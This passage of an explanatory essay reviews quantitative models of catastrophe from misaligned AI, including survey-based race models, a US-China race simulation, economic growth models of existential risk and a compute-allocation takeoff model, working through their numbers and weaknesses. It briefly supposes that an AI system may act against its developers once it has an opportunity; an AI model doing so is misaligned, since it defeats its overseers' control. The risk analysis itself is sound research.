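It would be surprising if other disasters made much difference. To explain half of the reduction, they would have to come first in about one in six of the cases where a catastrophe from out-of-control AI would otherwise have come before alignment. That requires about a 0.5 percent chance of disaster each year over the roughly 33 years between the survey and the median catastrophe date. At that rate, the chance of a disaster within a century would be 40 percent, which seems high for asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and totalitarianism combined. Deliberate misuse of AI could account for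 some of the risk, but the essay does not separate these causes.

The way the model draws dates may also make alignment look more likely to win. It picks values at random from the survey answers, so it can pair one person's date for catastrophe with another person's date for alignment. Suppose one respondent expects catastrophe in 2035 and alignment in 2040, while another expects catastrophe in 2070 and alignment in 2080. Both expect catastrophe first, but if the model draws the two dates separately, alignment wins in the quarter of races that pair catastrophe in 2070 with alignment in 2040. Drawing both dates from the same respondent would preserve how each person thinks they are related.

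Missing answers bias the result in the opposite direction. The author assumed that respondents who gave no date for alignment thought it impossible, partly because of their comments. If five of 42 respondents had merely skipped the question, the model would wrongly treat alignment as impossible in about 12 percent of simulated races. The author says a new version of the survey should ask about this explicitly.

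Treating alignment as one event may also overstate the risk, since partial progress gives no protection in the model. In an exploratory version, alignment could also win if researchers developed a test that showed whether an AI was aligned before anyone exposed it to dangerous situations. Governments could then ban unsafe systems while they still had the power to. This change moved a large amount of probability from catastrophe to alignment, and the author guessed that a convincing multi-step model might halve the risk again. But the exploratory version assumes the test works and governments act on it.

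For questions about compute, the model's most serious limitation is that only the passage of time brings a solution closer. A developer that doubled the share of its compute devoted to safety would not change the date of alignment. The model also can't represent Amodei's claim that safety research has become more productive. At the model's average rate, the extra year or two he wants would add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a good future, about a tenth of what McAleese's figure implies before subtracting the danger from other threats.

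The essay acknowledges most of these problems. It lists as weaknesses that money or expertise might limit alignment more than time does, that a solution might take several steps, and that governments might respond to the danger by changing how much they fund research. It also acknowledges that the model is more complicated than Carlsmith's and awkwardly built, because it forces dates into a structure designed for fixed probabilities. The author claims no expertise in AI risk or survey design, and notes that some survey questions were ambiguous and did not ask specifically about catastrophe by 2070.

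The case for including dates is stronger than the case for the figure of 6.7 percent. Carlsmith's product can account for any belief about timing, because a person who expects a solution in time can lower the probability of a premise. But they have to do that calculation in their head, and the product cannot show how the answer changes if AI arrives later. The three-runner model makes the timing assumption explicit. In that model, dates make much less difference when catastrophe is expected soon, so the reduction of a third shouldn't be applied to the shorter timelines that many people hold today.

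### Two finish lines and automated research

Another forum model uses no survey and compares only two dates, when capability research makes AI powerful enough to cause an existential catastrophe and when alignment research shows people how to align such a system. Alignment research has to get there first, and alignment then has to keep improving as AI becomes more powerful, whereas in the three-runner model a solution removes the danger forever.

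The main risk in the model arises when AI systems do most research. If automation speeds up capability and alignment research equally, whichever is behind stays behind. Suppose that at today's speed capability research needs another eight years and alignment research another ten. If AI makes both ten times faster, capability research finishes in about ten months and alignment research in a year. The gap shrinks from two years to about ten weeks, but catastrophe still becomes possible first. Alignment research would need to be at least 12.5 times faster than today to finish at the same time. A gap stated in years is therefore also ambiguous, because it could assume either today's research speed or the speed after automation.

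Alignment could still catch up in three ways. Automation might help alignment more than capabilities, since capability progress depends heavily on adding hardware while alignment depends more on ideas. Companies could give automated researchers more alignment work, or alignment could turn out to be easy. The post that proposes the model expresses doubt about all three. Better theory might let developers build AGI with existing hardware, in which case automated thinking would also help capability research. Capability research also has more people, which gives it an advantage as long as AI only multiplies what human researchers can do. If many companies automate research at about the same time, those with most of the research capacity would have to put alignment first, but they gave it little priority when the post appeared.

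These objections do not establish that alignment will lose, and the post expresses little confidence in the model. The argument depends mainly on which kind of research is ahead when automation begins and which speeds up more. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that AI will make most areas of capability research ten times faster before it does the same for most areas of safety research. In the example above, if only capability research sped up tenfold, it would finish in about ten months, with more than nine years of alignment work still to do. *How hard a problem is alignment* also concludes that, on its author's timelines, alignment work will very likely not be finished in time. Both are individual forecasts about research that has no agreed unit of progress.

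### A simulated race between the United States and China

Other forum models simulate races between countries. niplav's *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing* (2024) examines whether the United States should race China to build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Its simulation uses squigglepy, a Python library for calculations with uncertain numbers. The model gives each possible winner its own probability of doom, which accounts for whatever safety work that winner would do, and does not include a date for alignment.

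A value of 0 means extinction, and 1 means that an international project builds the technology without time pressure and avoids catastrophe. The other numbers are niplav's guesses.

| Who builds transformative AI first | Average probability of doom | Average value without doom | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, in a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| China, in a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
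| China, with the United States not racing | 15% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| International project | 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 |

For the race, the model draws a date for each country and takes the earlier one. The American dates have a median of about 2037, and the Chinese ones follow the same distribution about a year later. Racing has a slightly higher average value than not racing (0.754 compared with 0.722), which surprised niplav.

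The averages imply that the United States wins only about 53 percent of the simulated races, because the model draws the two dates separately from very wide distributions, so a one-year lead has little effect on who wins. niplav acknowledges that the comparison is not quite correct. If China's date were on average one year after the American date, with a standard deviation of one year, the United States would win 84 percent of the time and racing would have a value of about 0.82.

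The more basic objection is that the model assumes China will certainly win if the United States stops racing, and that China will slow down by only a fixed four years. As a reader pointed out, a slower United States might still win, and China might slow down much more if it no longer felt pressure to compete. On the original figures, not racing is as good as racing if the United States would still win about a quarter of the time, with the same prospects in those cases as if it had raced. The two policies are also equally good if the probability of doom under an unhurried China is 11 percent instead of 15. With the corrected one-year lead, that probability would have to fall to about 3 percent. Which policy looks better therefore depends on guesses about how rivals respond, which the model fixes in advance.

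The model is more favourable to an international project than its stated threshold implies. niplav says that advocating for one is better than racing if it has at least a 20 percent chance of success, but tested only 10 and 20 percent. The two options are equal at about 12 or 13 percent, based on the model's averages. The difference matters in the fictional conversation that frames the post, where one speaker finds a 10 percent chance plausible but 20 percent too high to believe.

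## Growth models that divide resources between consumption and safety

The forum models fix in advance how much a society protects itself, but in economists' models of long-run growth, society chooses by dividing workers, researchers or output between consumption and safety. Catastrophe in these models means any man-made disaster that ends or permanently ruins civilisation, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. This section gives hazards per year because most of these models run over centuries.

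Chad Jones (2016) built a model in which researchers can look for ideas that raise consumption or ideas that save lives. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their wellbeing, so they care more about living longer. If this effect is strong enough, the best policy shifts researchers toward life-saving ideas, even though consumption then grows more slowly than it could.

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) lists evidence that rich countries have shifted resources toward safety. Health takes a growing share of research and of total spending, and the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental regulations has risen sharply since 1970. But this evidence is correlational and mostly concerns familiar dangers such as illness and pollution. Countries that spend more on hospitals as they get richer may still neglect a rare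 disaster that nobody has experienced.

### A hazard that depends on consumption and safety

Jones's model concerns the deaths of individuals, which consumption does not cause. Aschenbrenner (2020) adapted it to catastrophes that technology itself makes possible, in a paper called *Existential risk and growth*. The hazard function is

δ = δ̄ × C^ε × H^(−β).

- δ is the hazard of catastrophe in a given year, and δ̄ is a constant that sets its overall level.
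- C is society's total consumption, which brings dangerous technologies with it.
- H is the total output of safety goods, such as laboratory protection or arms-control treaties.
- ε is the percentage by which the hazard rises when consumption rises by 1 percent.
- β is the percentage by which it falls when safety output rises by 1 percent.

Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft of the paper uses ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3 for illustration. If consumption and safety output both double, the hazard rises by a factor of 2^0.1, or about 7 percent. A society that always spent the same share on safety would therefore become more dangerous as it grew. To keep the hazard steady while consumption doubled, it would have to increase safety output by a factor of about 2.5.

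If β were larger than ε, growth would reduce the hazard even with a fixed safety share. Aschenbrenner thinks this is unlikely, because technology seems to have become more dangerous over the past century even though societies apparently devoted a larger share of their output to safety. He found no good data on that spending.

Survival is possible only if (ε − β)/β is below the percentage growth in output per person that results from 1 percent growth in population. Otherwise, safety research can't keep up with the growing economy and catastrophe is certain. Aschenbrenner cites a range of 0.5 to 2 for this limit and suspects that the low end is more realistic. His illustrative values of ε and β give a ratio of 0.33, which is low enough. But if the limit is 0.5 and ε is 0.4, survival becomes impossible once β falls below about 0.27, so a small error in β could reverse the model's conclusion.

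### Why a richer society spends more on safety

The shift to safety depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a parameter γ. A higher γ means that value falls faster. If c is consumption per person, Aschenbrenner's formula for the value of a year of life, as a multiple of yearly consumption, is

ũ = ū × c^(γ − 1) − 1/(γ − 1),

where ū is a constant that sets how good life is compared with death. The draft uses γ = 1.5 and sets ũ to 4 today, which would fit a person who consumes $20,000 a year and values a year of life at $80,000. With today's consumption as the unit, ū is 6 and the formula becomes 6√c − 2. If consumption quadruples to $80,000, the multiple rises to 10 and a year of life is worth $800,000. The person is four times as rich but values a year of life ten times as much.

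A planner who wants to make people as well off as possible then moves workers until one more worker does equal good in either sector. The resulting rule is

safety workers / consumption workers = βδṽ / (1 − εδṽ),

where ṽ is the value of a person's whole future, measured in years of current consumption. The product δṽ is therefore the expected yearly loss from catastrophe as a fraction of yearly consumption. The numerator represents the benefit of more safety, and the denominator the benefit of more consumption after subtracting the danger it adds. With 5 percent of workers in safety, as in the draft's starting point, δṽ is about 0.16. If it doubles, the rule puts about 10 percent of workers in safety.

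At first the hazard rises because people are too poor to give up much consumption. As they get richer, ṽ rises and workers move into safety, until safety output grows fast enough to outweigh growing consumption. The hazard then falls, in the long run at γ − 1 times the growth rate of consumption per person (half that rate if γ is 1.5). Economists call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar theory about pollution.

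The planner doesn't need to care much about future generations, and in the simulation it discounts the future by 2 percent a year. But if ε exceeds β and γ is 1 or less, the hazard never falls quickly enough, and catastrophe is certain in the long run. Aschenbrenner cites studies of financial markets and labour supply that suggest γ is above 1. Those studies are based on how people treat ordinary gains and losses, and the model assumes the same preferences hold in societies many times richer than today's.

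### How faster growth can lower total risk

Faster growth can reduce the total risk of catastrophe if it shortens the dangerous period. If existing technology carries a state hazard, a society that stops growing faces that hazard forever, and catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly hazard might be lower than it is now, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if such shocks recurred often enough, one of those standoffs would end in disaster.

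Aschenbrenner's draft simulates a society whose hazard today is 0.1 percent a year. Its chance of surviving indefinitely is 19.3 percent. If population grows at 2 percent a year instead of 1 percent for 30 years, the economy grows faster and the chance of survival rises to 20.8 percent. The yearly hazard initially rises faster than it would with slower growth, and even hundreds of years later an observer would conclude that growth had made the world more dangerous. But people also become rich enough to demand safety sooner, so the hazard peaks earlier and its total over time is lower.

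Extra growth must leave society permanently richer to raise the chance of survival. In the draft's simulation of 40 years of faster population growth followed by 40 years of none, the chance of survival falls by about 0.17 percentage points, because the boom adds danger without bringing the safe period closer.

In a simpler model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let technology grow by 2 percent a year and let society decide how much potential consumption to give up for safety. The hazard is again 0.1 percent today, but the chance of survival is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Expecting faster growth can also make people safer now, because a better future is worth more protection.

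The two simulations start from the same hazard, but their survival probabilities differ by more than 45 percentage points, largely because the hazard starts falling after about 25 years in one and only after centuries in the other. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose their parameters partly to make the curve easy to see, so the survival probabilities don't indicate the actual risk. Faster growth raises them by only a few points, which is much less than the uncertainty that comes from not knowing when the hazard would peak.

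Trammell and Aschenbrenner concluded in December 2025 that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, growing faster gives people more consumption and a better chance of survival. This argument depends on three assumptions: existing technology is dangerous even if progress stops, people spend more on safety as they get richer, and that spending reduces the hazard.

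### When faster growth makes things worse

Suppose that a society growing at normal speed faces a state hazard of 0.5 percent a year for 30 years and 2 percent a year for the next 30. By year 60 it is rich enough to remove the danger. The table compares this path with growth at double speed, first under the state hazard and then under a step hazard with the same total.

| Kind of hazard and speed of growth | Cumulative hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
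|---|---|---|
| State hazard, normal growth | 0.75 | 53% |
| State hazard, double speed, danger ends in year 30 | 0.375 | 31% |
| State hazard, double speed, danger still ends in year 60 | 0.975 | 62% |
| Step hazard, normal growth | 0.75 | 53% |
| Step hazard, double speed, yearly hazard doubles | 0.75 | 53% |
| Step hazard, double speed, yearly hazard quadruples | 1.50 | 78% |

Doubling the speed of scientific progress helps only if safety keeps pace. If safety still arrives in year 60, society reaches the more dangerous technology in year 15 instead of year 30 and is exposed to it for 45 years instead of 30. In Clancy's example from biology, faster science could let terrorists design new viruses sooner, while the defences might come from AI companies whose progress doesn't depend on publicly funded science.

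Stagnation also looks better over a short horizon. A society that stops growing at the start of this example, when the hazard is 0.5 percent a year, takes 150 years to accumulate the hazard of the normal path. Stagnation is still fatal in the long run, but someone who cares mainly about the next century could prefer it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their result requires everything that affects the hazard to speed up together. Proposals to pace AI would slow capability research while safety research continues, so the argument for faster growth doesn't refute them, though it does count against slowing all technology equally. McAleese argues for delaying AI, but he thinks that waiting hundreds or thousands of years would probably be unwise, because the benefits of alignment research would eventually shrink and other dangerous technologies could appear in the meantime.

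For step hazard, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the yearly hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If policy doesn't change, faster progress reduces total risk when ζ is below 1 and increases it when ζ is above 1. In the table, the case where doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard corresponds to ζ = 2.

A good policy response can make speed less harmful. Once the planner has started to spend on safety, a brief acceleration increases total risk only if ζ is above 1 + β/(γ − 1). Here β is the simpler model's measure of how strongly the hazard falls when society gives up consumption. With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the limit is 5 instead of 1. The limit rises because one safety measure can cover several dangerous experiments, as when wastewater monitoring gives early warning of a pandemic from any laboratory. Equipment that each laboratory has to buy separately does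 not have this advantage. In AI, a monitoring method that worked on every new model would share the advantage of wastewater monitoring, but tests that researchers must redesign for each model would not.

The assumption of a single planner is harder to defend. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's paper, Carl Shulman objects that even rich countries may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. If so, wealth alone will not move resources into safety. Aschenbrenner notes that protection from catastrophe is a global public good and that real societies are unlikely to fund it at the best level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that slowing down is safer only if policy failure is severe and long-lasting, but rivalry between AI developers could be such a failure.

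### How much risk to accept and how much to spend

Jones (2024) asked when AI progress should continue and when it should stop. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that, without safety spending, the hazard in Jones's model is essentially proportional to the growth rate of technology. All the danger is then step hazard, and the risk of each step doesn't depend on how fast it is taken. Stopping removes the danger completely, so the decision that matters is how far to advance technology.

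Suppose, using illustrative numbers that are not Jones's own, that consumption grows in line with technology and each 1 percent of growth adds 0.1 percentage points to the cumulative hazard. Further growth is then worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times yearly consumption. Today's multiple is 4. With γ = 1.5, society should stop once consumption has quadrupled, having accepted a 13 percent chance of catastrophe. With γ = 1, the multiple rises so slowly that society should continue until consumption is about 400 times today's level, accepting a 45 percent chance of catastrophe.

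Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, found a similar sensitivity to γ in a model where the hazard of extinction rises with consumption. When γ is above 1, their planner tolerates very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth. When γ is 1 or below, the planner tolerates much more, especially if AI makes growth very fast. Two people who agree about the danger of AI could therefore disagree about whether to build it because they value extra wealth differently.

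In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) moved from whether to accept the risk to how much to spend on reducing it. The value of life again gives a sense of scale. If each year of life is worth four times yearly consumption, someone with 40 years left has a future worth 160 years of consumption, ignoring discounting. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is then worth about 1.6 years of consumption to them, even if they care nothing about later generations. Spending 1 percent of one year's consumption would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by only about 0.006 percentage points.

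On this calculation, a large budget is easy to justify if safety spending works, and the main uncertainty is how much risk each dollar removes. Gan notes that Jones ends by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that AI developers use, should fund safety research. Such a tax would also make safety research more expensive unless governments exempted that research.

### When compute does the research and the danger lasts months

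Wealth grows too slowly to protect people during an eighteen-month takeoff. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, it rises by about 3 percent over the period, and the value of a year of life rises from 4 to about 4.1 times yearly consumption. Even growth of 30 percent a year would raise it only to 5.3. Meanwhile, the hazard in Gan's scenario grows about 250-fold at full speed. Developers or governments would have to decide to fund safety before people became much richer.

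Compute could make that decision easier to carry out. Moving most workers and scientists into safety takes centuries in Aschenbrenner's simulation, but a developer can reassign chips much faster. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool". A planner would still have to recognise the danger in time, persuade rival developers to act, and have safety experiments ready that could use the chips well.

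Replacing labour with compute also changes what drives growth. In Aschenbrenner's model, new ideas ultimately depend on a growing population, which raises total consumption and therefore the hazard. If AI systems did the research, safety output could grow while population and consumption stayed constant, and the hazard would fall. This would remove the case in which catastrophe is certain, provided that consumption causes the danger. But if the danger comes from AI capability, compute that could be used for safety can also be used to build more dangerous systems.

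The models also differ on the best time to invest in safety. In the models of Jones and Aschenbrenner, society moves resources into safety as it gets richer, whereas in Gan's model more compute goes to safety early, relative to the compute that serves customers. Gan gives three reasons for the difference: a given service to customers is worth the same at every date, danger ends with the takeoff period, and the pace of safety research depends on its share of compute. Under these assumptions, knowledge gained early can protect against more of the danger still to come.

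Whether a faster takeoff could reduce risk also depends on the assumption that danger ends with the takeoff period. In the growth models, getting through the dangerous years faster reduces risk because society becomes rich enough to pay for its own safety. A takeoff instead ends with AI that outperforms top human experts, and that AI may not be safe. If it is still misaligned, a faster takeoff brings the greatest danger sooner and leaves researchers less time to prepare.

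## Safety knowledge as a stock that lowers the hazard

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, treats alignment as a stock of safety knowledge. In this model, the outcome depends on whether that stock grows fast enough to offset the danger of more capable AI.

The model appears in several preprints from October and November 2026, all by Gan alone. Gan used Claude, an AI system made by Anthropic, to derive and check the algebra, write the calibration and simulation code, and edit the text, then checked the output and took responsibility for it. Readers can check most of the formulas by hand, but the simulations are harder to verify. The preprints all use the same takeoff model, so they aren't independent evidence for one another.

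### The four equations

The first equation describes the growth of compute:

K(t) = K₀ × e^(Gt)

Here t is the number of months since the takeoff period began, K₀ is the developer's compute at the start of that period, and G is the monthly growth rate of compute. With compute doubling every six months, G is (ln 2)/6, or about 0.116.

The second equation gives the speed of capability research:

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

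As before, F is capability and x is the research share, so xK is the compute that goes to capability research. The exponent ε is 1/2, so quadrupling that compute doubles the speed of capability progress. AI systems do much of the research, so speed also depends on φ(F), the research productivity of the developer's best model. Over the takeoff period, φ(F) rises tenfold, and the eightfold growth in compute multiplies speed by √8, or 2.8. At full speed, capability therefore advances about 28 times faster at the end than at the start. The first half of the capability range takes 15 months and the second half takes three.

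The third equation describes how safety knowledge grows:

dS/dt = σ × y(s)

S is the stock of safety knowledge, which starts at zero, and s is the safety share. The safety yield σ is the knowledge that a month of research adds when safety gets its usual 5 percent of compute. The learning multiplier y(s) adjusts this for other shares:

y(s) = 1/2 + 1/2 × √(s/0.05)

Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, because developers also learn by studying models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns. With the fitted yield of 0.086 a month, the formula gives these rates:

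| Safety share | Learning multiplier | Later hazard removed by one month of learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 4.2% |
| 5% | 1.00 | 8.3% |
| 10% | 1.21 | 9.9% |
| 20% | 1.50 | 12.1% |
| 55% | 2.16 | 17.0% |
| 100% | 2.74 | 21.0% |

Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only a fifth. Even a developer that put all its compute into safety research would learn less than three times as fast as usual.

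The fourth equation combines capability and knowledge to give the hazard of catastrophe:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) and k(F) are again the state and step hazards. Multiplying k(F) by the speed of progress converts it to a monthly rate. The factor e^(−S) represents the protection from safety knowledge and reduces both hazards by the same proportion. Adding 0.69 (ln 2) to S halves the hazard at a given capability and speed.

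### Where the numbers come from

The most influential numbers come from the worked example by the AI Futures Project, which presents them "for the sake of example" as the conclusions of imaginary risk assessors. These assessors think a safety-case regime, in which the government limits each company's risk, could achieve the 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Gan adds assumptions about compute and research, then fits the remaining values.

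| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's example |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's example |
| Probability under a safety-case regime | 40% | AI Futures Project's example |
| Number of leading companies | 3 | AI Futures Project's example |
| Shares for capability research, safety research and customers | 50%, 5%, 45% | Assumption |
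| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Assumption |
| Response of research speed to compute, ε | 1/2 | Assumption |
| Rise in research productivity, φ(F) | Tenfold | Assumption |
| Safety learning that needs no dedicated compute | Half | Assumption |
| State hazard as a share of all hazard at full speed | Half | Assumption |
| Hazard that falls in the second half of the capability range | Three quarters | Assumption |
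| Safety yield, σ | 0.086 a month | Fitted to the 40% |

To fit σ, Gan represents the safety-case regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. During the pause, compute stops growing and safety research continues at its usual share. The developer then follows the full-speed path a year late. A year of research at the fitted rate adds 12 × 0.0861 = 1.03 to safety knowledge, which multiplies every later hazard by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36.

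The year of research reduces the full-speed cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. The pause adds 0.018, because the existing model remains dangerous while the developer waits. The total is 0.511, which corresponds to a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. This probability falls as σ rises, so the σ used here is the smallest that brings it down to 40 percent.

This interpretation of the regime is debatable because Gan puts all the extra time at the start, whereas the AI Futures Project wants most of it late in the takeoff period, when AI systems are more dangerous and more useful for alignment research. A pause at month 12 can't undo the risk already taken, and waiting is more dangerous by then, so research would have to be more productive to reach 40 percent. The same fitting method would give a σ of about 0.13.

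The regime would also reduce risk in ways unrelated to research time, because companies would have reason to use safer but less efficient designs, monitor their models more closely and withdraw any that misbehaved. In Gan's fit, safety research accounts for the whole reduction. If it accounted for only half of the fall in cumulative hazard, σ would be about 0.034. These two alternatives differ by a factor of four, although both use the same 75 and 40 percent figures.

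The fit is much less sensitive to the length of the takeoff period. Gan repeats the fit with a 36-month period and gets a σ of 0.084. Gan also considers a safer world in which the probability at full speed is 25 percent and the safety-case regime reduces it to 10 percent. That leaves σ unchanged, because every hazard shrinks by the same proportion.

The fitted σ also determines how dangerous AI would be without safety research. Gan chooses the hazard that a developer faces at full speed, after allowing for its safety research, and works backwards to find h(F) and k(F). By the end of the takeoff period, the developer has accumulated 1.55 units of knowledge and faces a hazard of 1.20 a month. Without that knowledge the hazard would be 5.6 a month, though neither hazard has been observed.

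If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the effect on risk depends on what we hold fixed. If AI without safety research is as dangerous as before, the chance of catastrophe at full speed rises from 75 to 93.5 percent. If we hold that chance at 75 percent, AI without safety research must be less dangerous than Gan assumes. Gan uses both conventions, and they can lead to different conclusions about whether a policy reduces risk.

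### Halving the research share

Suppose a developer cuts its research share from 50 to 25 percent. Research speed at any given date and capability falls to √(1/2), or 71 percent, of what it was. Gan finds that the takeoff period then lasts 22.1 months. If compute were not growing, it would last √2 times as long as before the cut, or 25.5 months.

The difference arises because the slower developer has more compute by the time it reaches each level. Research capacity is the square root of research compute and doubles every 12 months, so the total accumulated by month t is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1. The full-speed developer finishes at month 18, when this expression equals 2^1.5 − 1 = 1.83. The slower developer has 71 percent of that capacity, so it finishes when the expression reaches 1.83 × √2 = 2.59, at month 22.1.

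If the freed compute goes to customers, safety learning continues at its usual monthly rate for another 4.1 months. This raises the final stock of knowledge from 1.55 to 1.90 and lowers the modeled chance of catastrophe from 75 to 66 percent. If the compute goes to safety research, the safety share rises to 30 percent and learning becomes 1.72 times as fast. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 29 percent over the same 22.1-month takeoff period. In this example, most of the potential benefit of slowing down therefore comes from moving the freed compute to safety research.

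### The value of a month of delay

Gan weighs the extra time for safety research against the extra exposure with a formula for the value of a short pause:

value of a month = m × A − w

In this formula, m is the safety knowledge gained during the month and A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, so m × A is roughly the future hazard that the new knowledge removes. The exposure term w is the current model's state hazard, after allowing for existing safety knowledge. The formula assumes that the developer resumes its old path after the pause, so the pause delays every later step by the same amount of time. A positive result means waiting reduces the chance of catastrophe.

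The table applies the formula to the full-speed path with the safety share kept at 5 percent.

| Month | Hazard still ahead | Removed by a month of learning | Added by waiting a month | Value of the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | +0.117 |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | +0.088 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.090 | 0.051 | +0.039 |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

A one-month pause at the start reduces the chance of catastrophe by about three percentage points. The value of a pause becomes negative at month 15.9, because by then the current model is very dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. Moving the freed compute into safety research increases m and keeps the value positive until month 16.7.

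These dates depend on the assumption that the danger ends at month 18. A pause at month 17 looks unwise in the model partly because the developer is a month away from safety. If the final AI system were still dangerous, A would be larger and the pause could be worthwhile.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a case where the value of delay is always negative. State hazard is the same at every capability level, there is no step hazard, and safety knowledge grows at a steady rate. The first 18 months are then equally dangerous at any speed, because the hazard depends only on how much knowledge has accumulated by each date. A slower developer faces the same danger during those months, plus the danger of the additional months it takes.

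For example, suppose the state hazard before any safety knowledge is 0.02 a month throughout. With the fitted σ, the chance of catastrophe is 16.7 percent if the takeoff period lasts 18 months and 17.9 percent if it lasts 22.1 months. Safety research keeps reducing the hazard, but each extra month still adds a little risk, and the chance would reach 20.7 percent if the takeoff never finished. Delay increases the risk here only because the state hazard ends with the takeoff period. If the same state hazard continued afterward, the long-run chance would be 20.7 percent at every speed.

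Even when danger rises with capability, delay can also be harmful if safety research achieves nothing. Suppose σ is zero and the hazards are set so that the chance of catastrophe at full speed is still 75 percent. Halving the research share then raises the chance to 77 percent, because the developer spends longer at the dangerous capability levels. With the fitted σ, the same slowdown lowers it from 75 to 66 percent.

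### Knowledge that fades or gets harder to find

In the basic model, safety knowledge gained from a weak AI system protects just as well against a much stronger one. Gan relaxes this assumption by letting knowledge lose value as capability rises:

dS/dt = σ × y(s) − d × S × dF/dt

The constant d measures how quickly knowledge becomes outdated. If d is ln 2, half of the initial knowledge remains at the end of the takeoff period. Knowledge becomes outdated only when capability advances, so a pause doesn't reduce it.

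Early safety research is much less effective if some of its knowledge doesn't survive to the final model. A year of work at the start adds 1.03 units of knowledge, which removes 64 percent of the final model's hazard if all of it survives but only 40 percent if half does. Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start, with research compute moved into safety, reduces the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points if all knowledge carries over and by 44 points if half does.

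Some loss of safety knowledge seems likely, since a test designed for a chatbot may be of little use for a system that plans for months. But general methods for examining a model's internals could stay useful longer than any particular test. A single value of d can represent gradual loss, but not the sudden failure of a method that works well up to some level of capability.

The form of the protection factor is also optimistic. Because the hazard is multiplied by e^(−S), each month of research at the usual share cuts the remaining later hazard by 8.3 percent, however much researchers already know. At a given capability, steady research would therefore halve the hazard every eight months and reduce it by a factor of 62 over four years.

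The hazard is harder to reduce in Aschenbrenner's growth model. With its illustrative value of β = 0.3, society has to produce about ten times as many safety goods for each halving of the hazard. If each halving in Gan's model took twice as long as the previous one, four years of research would reduce the hazard by a factor of about seven instead of 62, and 18 months would reduce it by a factor of about three instead of five. Whether halvings get harder therefore matters most for proposals that try to gain several years for research.

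### Danger after the takeoff period

The basic model stops counting hazard when the takeoff period ends. Gan justifies this by suggesting that the final AI system, if people still control it, could help align its successors. This is possible, but 18 months without a catastrophe doesn't show that an AI system is aligned, because it may not yet have had a good opportunity to act against its developers.

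The overall chance of catastrophe depends heavily on this assumption. At the end of a full-speed takeoff, the state hazard is about 0.60 a month after allowing for safety knowledge. If it continues from that level while safety research reduces it at the usual rate σ, the total future hazard is 0.60/σ, or about 7. Adding the 1.386 from the takeoff period puts the overall chance of catastrophe above 99.9 percent.

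If about 7 percent of the final state hazard continues, the later period adds 0.46 to the cumulative hazard and raises the overall chance of catastrophe from 75 to 84 percent. Gan studies the cases with and without this continuing hazard, but scales down the earlier hazards to keep the total chance at 75 percent. This makes policies easier to compare, but it hides how much more dangerous the world would be if the original takeoff estimate were correct and the danger then continued.

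If danger continues after the takeoff, late safety research is more valuable, because new knowledge protects people afterwards as well as in the takeoff's last few months. Exactly when the takeoff ends also matters less. The AI Futures Project's 75 percent refers only to the full-speed takeoff, so its example gives no figure for what happens afterwards.

### A share of compute or an amount

The eightfold growth in compute over a full-speed takeoff makes capability research 2.8 times faster at a given level of capability. It doesn't speed up safety learning, which depends only on its share of compute and not on the total amount.

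The effect is greatest near the end of the capability range. Safety researchers have 15 months during the first half of the range and add 1.30 units of knowledge. During the second half, where three quarters of the hazard falls, they have three months and add only 0.25 units.

One argument for using the share is that studying a larger model takes more compute. Researchers may need eight times as many chips to repeat last year's tests on this year's model. But larger models also take more compute to train, and in the equation for capability research, additional compute still speeds up progress. Assuming that extra chips help only capability research therefore requires evidence specific to safety research.

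Gan also considers a version where safety learning grows with the amount of compute:

dS/dt = σ × [1/2 + 1/2 × √(s/0.05) × e^(Gt/2)]

The compute-dependent part of learning now doubles every 12 months, like capability research capacity. At a constant 5 percent share, safety research is 1.5 times as fast after a year and 1.9 times as fast after 18 months. The final stock of knowledge at full speed is 2.14 instead of 1.55. If h(F) and k(F) stay the same, the chance of catastrophe at full speed falls from 75 to 59 percent.

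Slowing down also becomes more useful. The table compares the effect of halving the research share under the two assumptions, with the freed compute going to customers.

| Safety learning depends on | Catastrophe at full speed | Catastrophe with half the research share | Reduction in cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compute | 75% | 66% | 22% |
| Amount of compute | 59% | 42% | 40% |

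The slower path gains 4.1 months in both versions. If learning depends on the share of compute used for safety research, the extra months are no more productive than the first ones. If it depends on the amount, the developer learns faster because it has more chips for safety research when it reaches each dangerous level.

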